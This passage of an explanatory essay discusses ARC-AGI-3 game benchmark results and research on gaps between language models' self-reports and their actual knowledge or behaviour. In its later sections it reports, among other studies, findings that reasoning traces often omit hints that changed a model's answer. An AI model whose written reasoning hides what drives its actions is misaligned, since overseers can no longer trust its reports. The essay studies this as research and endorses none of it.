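Some recent models still score about as low as the ones in the audit. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, so the three failures may well persist in models like these.

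TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest that memory made more difference than extra reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest setting.

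Harnesses are also disputed because a specialised one can do part of the model's work. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He concedes that this can make comparisons between companies uneven, but considers that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

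### What later runs looked like

ARC Prize has also commented, more briefly, on later models' runs. Its notes on Opus 4.8 describe progress on discovering rules, but a familiar failure afterwards. In ar25, the model had worked out the mirror rule by frame 5, including which column acts as the mirror, and it cleared level 1 in 24 actions. In dc22, it realised at frame 30 that toggles connect the parts of a maze, and it cleared three levels. It then spent about 490 actions on level 4, going through five theories that contradicted one another. ARC Prize attributes this to the model misunderstanding why it had won the earlier levels. If so, this was the same failure as in ka59, two levels later.

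ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The foundation attributes this to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that the model turned the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

Astra went further in this direction. ARC Prize describes notes in an improvised shorthand that records where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in which order. One entry for the game wa30 gives the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it faces and that it is carrying nothing. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. One program for the maze game tu93 compared predictions with observations. A similar check might have exposed Opus 4.7's false theory in ka59. With the Adapter, Astra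 needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels.

These accounts are less systematic than the audit in May. They pick out examples of good play, and ARC Prize doesn't describe comparing the runs with a written strategy. The figures from Liu and colleagues usefully correct the impression those examples give, since Astra completed only 12 of the 25 public games in the Standard harness and failed to retain many rules.

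### What the failures say about language models

The Decoder expected the audit to encourage critics who already regard language models as sophisticated pattern matchers without real understanding. On this view, GPT-5.5 called ls20 Breakout because it was interpolating between games it had seen, and Opus 4.7 took a lucky win in ka59 as proof because it was following correlations instead of causes. A paper by the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, argues more broadly that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, that their successes depend on elaborate software built for each game, and that they lack the means to build up knowledge over a long period of play.

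Later results undermine the stronger versions of this argument. Language models' scores rose sharply in six months, and one model's score tripled when it retained its own reasoning. Neither would have happened if language models were incapable of working out an unfamiliar game. The general settings OpenAI used contain nothing specific to any game. The people in the think-aloud study also drew misleading comparisons and accepted false rules, so such errors don't show that a player is incapable of understanding.

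However, this evidence does not meet the sceptics' standard for general game playing. Togelius and colleagues ask for a system that can learn any new video game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took people 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals and no element of chance. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

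A newer objection is that developers may have trained their models on games of this type. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It also reports a test by Guanghan Ning on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

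Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one poor result may be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on his collection as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Audits can provide some evidence on this point, because a system that already knows a type of game should often state its rules before seeing them operate. Liu and colleagues found that Astra did so for 9.3% of mechanisms in the Standard harness and 5.6% with the Adapter. All the AI systems fell between 5.6% and 13.2%, so Astra, the strongest model they examined, did not stand out. This is weak evidence against the objection, since training on similar games might instead help a model recognise a rule as soon as it operates. The Adapter figure also rests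 on only 126 mechanisms. A stronger test would repeat this count on games that differ more from the public ones, and check whether early recognition and scores fall together.

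## Why a report can differ from what the system knows

A description can leave out something the system has learned, state a rule the system can't apply, or give a reason that had no effect on its moves. Checking the description against an answer key won't reveal any of these problems, because the key only shows whether the description is true of the game.

### People who can control a system they can't explain

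Psychologists found this kind of gap in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a simulated sugar factory. In each period, the participant chose how many workers to employ and tried to bring output to a target. Nobody told participants the rule, which in simple units was:

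- output = 2 × workforce − previous output, give or take a small random amount

With a workforce of 7, the factory makes about 10 units if it made 4 in the previous period, but only about 4 if it made 10. Practice made people better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control of the factory only if they also had to talk while they worked.

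Later researchers doubted that such results reveal knowledge people can't put into words. Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that a test of reportable knowledge has to ask about the knowledge people use. Someone may run the factory from a handful of remembered cases ("7 workers was right when output was low"), and a question about the general rule would miss those. Buchner, Funke and Berry noted in 1995 that people who control the system well keep it near the target, so they see fewer situations and may do worse on questions about the ones they haven't seen.

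A game tester can mistake a system's silence for hidden knowledge. A system that clears level 1 of the toy game in eight moves never bumps into a wall, so its failure to mention walls isn't evidence that it knows about them. If a tester suspects that a system knows more than it has said, the follow-up questions should cover situations the system has seen and ask about particular boards as well as general rules.

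### Reading a hidden fact from a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside a language model for knowledge it doesn't report. An *internal probe* is a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what probes could read from three models with the answers the same models gave when asked. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose activations are open to inspection.

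The models played three kinds of game. In a matrix game, two players each choose A or B every round, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In a simplified poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20. In The Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word. Everyone gives a one-word clue, then votes on who was bluffing.

To train and test a probe, the researchers:

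1. generated many games in which the hidden fact varied and they knew the right answer
2. saved the model's activations just before it chose an action
3. fitted a linear formula that turns those activations into a prediction of the fact, using 65% of the games
4. used another 15% to choose settings, such as which layer to read
5. measured accuracy on the remaining 20%

In plain notation, the formula is:

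- prediction = softmax(W × activations + b)

Training adjusts the parameters W and b but does not change the language model. Softmax turns the results into probabilities. To get the verbal answers, the researchers gave the model the same game record and asked it about the same fact in English.

A probe trained on thousands of labelled games might learn to compute the hidden fact itself, so the researchers also trained a linear formula on the raw game record, without the activations. They ran this control only on Llama in the matrix games.

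| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate | Could the raw record match the probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Opponent's strategy | Probe | Almost |
| Matrix game | Equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving alone) | Probe | No, it stayed at chance |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe | Not tested |
| The Chameleon | Secret word | Verbal answer | Not tested |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe | Not tested |

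The probe could have computed the opponent's strategy itself, because that strategy is close to a count of past choices. The equilibrium result is more convincing, but a network's layers combine their inputs in many ways, and a probe might find a useful combination that the model never computed for that purpose. A further analysis, using games where the opponent was one of two types, makes this less likely. It measured how much the activations shortened a code for the opponent's type. The early layers did not shorten it, while Llama's layer 40 shortened it by a factor of 1.85. This is consistent with the model working out the opponent's type partway through its layers.

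The comparison still gave the probes an advantage. In poker, a probe learned from 1,300 labelled games which cards tended to go with which bets, while the model had to answer without examples. The researchers had no trained probe for the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's own representation of each candidate word, and the verbal answers did better. The probes did better only in the four comparisons where they were trained on labelled examples.

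The models were also told to give only the answer, so they couldn't work it out in writing. Sobotka and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, and found strong improvements in almost all cases. The companies don't give outsiders access to those models' activations, so outsiders can't check whether a gap remains between what the activations encode and what the models report. Some of the apparent gap in the smaller models may just reflect the short answers they had to give.

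The activations also encoded the opponent's type only imperfectly, so the models were not just failing to report a complete picture. When a model only had to match the opponent's past choices to one of two stated strategies, probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type's strategy also depended on whether the round was red or blue, accuracy fell below 65% (chance was 50%).

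A novel game is a harder case, because the prompts for these models explained how each game worked, though some versions of the matrix game left out the payoffs. The hidden facts were mostly about other players, and the models didn't have to discover what counts as winning. Probing for a goal would also need a different design. In the toy game, the player always has to remove yellow, so a probe that always output "yes, yellow matters" would always be right. A tester would need many similar-looking games, with yellow mattering in only half of them. If the probe then identified the goal correctly in runs where the model described it wrongly, the model would have contained information about the goal that its description left out.

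Even then, the model might not use the information. In the matrix game, the researchers calculated that payoffs would have risen in about 95% of games if each model had chosen the best reply to the belief that the probe read from it. When they pushed the activations towards a particular belief about the opponent, the model's play moved towards the play that fits that belief in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. If a probe can read a fact that barely affects what the model says or does, the model knows that fact in a weak sense at most. A tester who finds such a fact has good reason to ask the question again with room for reasoning, but not to raise the mark.

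### Rules a model can state but not use

A model can also show the opposite gap, defining something correctly and then misapplying the definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this gap after Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

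Their argument starts from why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and one interpretation is correct. From this they define two terms:

- *keystone*: a smallest set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly
- *potemkin understanding*: answering every question in a keystone correctly while still having the wrong interpretation

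Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define the form incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one, so a few questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding. The same questions are enough for a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. Graders make the same assumption about games when their answer key gives full marks for one correct sentence about the goal.

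Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts. A tester could adapt each kind to the toy game.

| Task after a correct definition | Published rate | Wrong answers | In the toy game |
|---|---|---|---|
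| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% | Show the blue square on grey with yellow still on the board, and ask if the level is won |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% | Ask for a new level whose shortest route to grey misses yellow |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | Ask which wall to remove from level 1 so that the player can reach grey without touching yellow |

(The published classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. The wall to remove is the one directly below the fourth cell of the top row.)

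Classifying a board takes no planning, so a wrong classification is better evidence of misunderstanding than a failure to win. It also takes seconds, so a tester can ask about dozens of boards.

The researchers also checked whether models gave consistent answers. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then was asked in a separate conversation which of the two it was. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. For a game, the tester could ask the system to draw a winning board, then ask a copy of the system whether that board is a win. The copy would have the same record of play but would not have seen the drawing request.

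A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group, only examples of mistakes that its authors think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The sugar factory task supports the point about people, since instruction improved their answers but not their control. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and it halves the figures for all three tasks. The paper says that the doubling applies only to classification, so the 40% error rate on the other two tasks stands. The post's author still considers the results some evidence that language models generalise badly.

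The study has other limitations. In an automated version, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong 31% of the time on average. They were wrong 33% of the time for o3-mini, even though it almost never contradicted itself in the simpler check, so the two procedures may not measure the same thing. In another analysis, the researchers required correct uses of a concept as well as a correct definition, and found that this only modestly improved their predictions of which models would succeed later. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly, which a model that gets 90% of independent questions right would do just 35% of the time. The models are also old, with none released after early 2025.

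*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. Research on the insides of language models has found many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some crude. The paper compares a model to a jury with a new panel each day that reads whatever notes earlier panels left. The jury delivers one verdict, though no juror followed the whole case. Similarly, the mechanisms that produce a good definition needn't be the ones that write the poem. A model can also perform poorly despite having a sound procedure, because other mechanisms outweigh it.

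Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that human brains also do many things at once, but they argue that people's abilities still occur together reliably enough for a good explanation to predict good performance. This is a claim about how often the abilities occur together, and the sugar factory is one case where they didn't.

### Explanations written by something other than the player

An explanation may also come from a program separate from the player. In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built a program that explains the moves of an agent in the arcade game *Frogger*. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move while they explained it aloud. A neural network then learned from more than 2,000 of these explanations to produce one for any move.

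The network receives the board (or just the part around the frog), the frog's position, the number of lives left and the latest move, but nothing about how the agent chose that move. An expert agent and one that moves at random would therefore get the same explanation whenever they made the same move in the same situation. Ehsan and colleagues say that these explanations don't reveal the agent's real decision process.

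People still found the network's explanations convincing. The researchers showed 128 people five short videos of the agent, each with three explanations to rate: one from the network, the human explanation the researchers considered best, and a human explanation picked at random. People rated the network's explanations well above the random ones and below the best human ones. Among other things, they judged whether an explanation made them confident in the agent's ability and helped them understand why it acted as it did. One participant said the explanations showed awareness "of upcoming dangers", though the agent might not have been aware of any.

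A language model test can accidentally separate choosing the moves from explaining them, for instance if a search program picks the moves and a language model writes the account. The tester can check for this by swapping in a player that moves at random. If the account still attributes sensible plans to the player, it describes what a sensible player would have been thinking.

### Reasons that did not drive the move

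A player can also come up with its own explanation and still get the reason wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

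The models in the matrix games showed a similar bias. Llama often gave the best reply to the opponent a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. The preference remained when B was listed first, so it was for the letter rather than the first option. Sobotka and colleagues didn't ask the models to justify their choices, but an explanation based on payoffs would have sounded reasonable without mentioning the letter.

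Reasoning traces can omit such influences too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old, and a model has little to reason about when a hint gives away the answer.

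A model needs its written reasoning more in a long game. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score roughly tripled once its harness stopped discarding its reasoning and oldest moves, so the reasoning probably affects play, though not every sentence in it has to. To test one sentence, the tester can give the system a copy of its notes with that sentence changed. In the toy game, this could mean replacing "remove yellow, then reach grey" with "remove red, then reach grey" and adding a red tile that does nothing. If the system still goes to yellow, it wasn't relying on that line. It may have another record of the rule, so the tester should edit every mention.

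Models don't always act on beliefs they have just stated, either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini estimated how its opponent would play and separately chose its own moves. Choosing the best reply to its own estimate would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of matrix games with two actions and 28.1% of those with three, so the gap between stated beliefs and moves seems to widen as the choice becomes harder. A player that gives the right goal and then makes a poor move may still have known the goal.

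A tester can also give a fresh copy of the model a record of the player's moves, without the original reasoning, and ask why the player made them. If the copy's explanation matches the player's, the player could have produced its explanation from the same record. The explanation may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that the player has special access to its own reasons.

### Models that describe their own behaviour correctly

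Some self-reports do track what a model has learned. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of choosing the riskier of two economic options. The examples never named or described the behaviour. When asked about itself, the model said it was bold and inclined to take risks, while a version trained on cautious choices described itself as cautious. Models trained to write insecure code also rated their own code as less secure.

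The model's answers about itself changed when it was trained to take risks, so they can't simply repeat what people say about AI systems. They are the best evidence against the view that everything a model says about itself is invented. But a tendency to take risks is a single broad trait, and the model learned it from many examples that changed its weights. A model playing a new game usually learns several specific rules within one run, from text in its context, with no change to its weights. It would be useful to know whether models report those rules as accurately when they have learned a game through training, since they then have no record of play to consult.

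### What different theories of understanding would accept

Whether any of these gaps counts against understanding depends on what understanding is. Some philosophers equate it with a set of abilities. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. One of his examples is a boy learning chess, who knows how to play if he normally makes the permitted moves and objects to forbidden ones, even if he can't state the rules. Being able to recite the rules isn't enough. Robert Brandom likewise holds that a student comes to understand mathematics by practising its moves until he masters them, without waiting for a moment of insight.

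On this view, describing a game is one ability among several. People who did well at running the sugar factory understood it at least in part, whatever they said afterwards. A model that can say "remove yellow, then reach grey" but misjudges which boards are wins would understand the game poorly. Someone who holds this view would want to see how well an agent describes the game, classifies boards and plays new layouts, and could give a good mark to an agent that never produces a sentence.

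*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) defines understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject relate, which lets one predict what will happen. Such a model also saves space, because one doesn't need to store what one can predict. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws. Abbreviating the words in those records would also have shortened them, but it would have taught nobody anything about the planets. Similarly, a program that only stores every move of a game and its result, however neatly, has a record of the game but no model of how it works.

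They also explain why asking for a description is appealing. Skill that holds up in new conditions is hard to observe, because we usually see only a few performances, often in familiar circumstances. They hypothesize that people use signs of understanding, such as a good explanation, as a shortcut for deciding whom to trust and learn from. The Potemkin results suggest that this shortcut is less reliable for language models, but without a human comparison nobody knows by how much.

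Someone who takes this view would treat the description as a clue to the inner model but give more weight to correct predictions about untried moves. They might also excuse a bad description. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people understand things through compact principles partly because they have to demonstrate their understanding and teach it to each other. A system without that pressure may develop what they call opaque understanding, predicting very well by means too complicated to state. Language models are a mixed case because they learn from many human explanations as well as from predicting text.

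Philosophers also disagree about which feature of understanding matters most. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* lists several, and each suggests a different question about the toy game:

- *causes*: what would happen if the square reached grey while yellow was still there?
- *control*: does the system still win when the walls move?
- *connections*: do its answers about the walls, the tiles and the goal fit together?
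- *unification*: does one rule cover both levels, or does the system remember a separate route for each?

A system can do well on one account of understanding and badly on another, so a tester should say which account a result supports. Brittleness counts against understanding on nearly all of them. In a 2023 survey of the debate about language models, Mitchell and Krakauer described unpredictable errors and weak generalisation as "key indicators" that AI systems lack understanding.

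Under the polyphonic account's stricter condition, a model understands something to the extent that it contains a sound mechanism for it, uses that mechanism reliably in the right situations, and the mechanism controls its output. By this standard, Llama had good information about its opponents in the matrix games, but that information had too little control over its moves. Descriptions and moves are both outputs, so on this account they can only suggest that the right mechanism is at work. Confirming it would require probing and intervening on the model's activations, which testers can't do with most commercial models.

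Finally, some people think understanding requires something beyond abilities and inner models. In his Chinese room argument (1980), John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. He concluded that running the right program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, a computer could describe the toy game perfectly and win every layout without understanding it, so no result of this test could show that the computer understands the game.

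Queloz and Beckmann discuss the related view that language models only match patterns. They reply that a doctor who holds this view still has to decide which of a model's diagnoses to trust. She will need to distinguish pattern-matching that follows the causes of a disease from pattern-matching that follows surface features, and that distinction restores most of what the word "understanding" was used for. In a game, the same distinction separates a system that can only recite "yellow, then grey" from one that also goes to yellow first in a layout it has never seen. This is a reason a sceptic might still want to run the test, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument.
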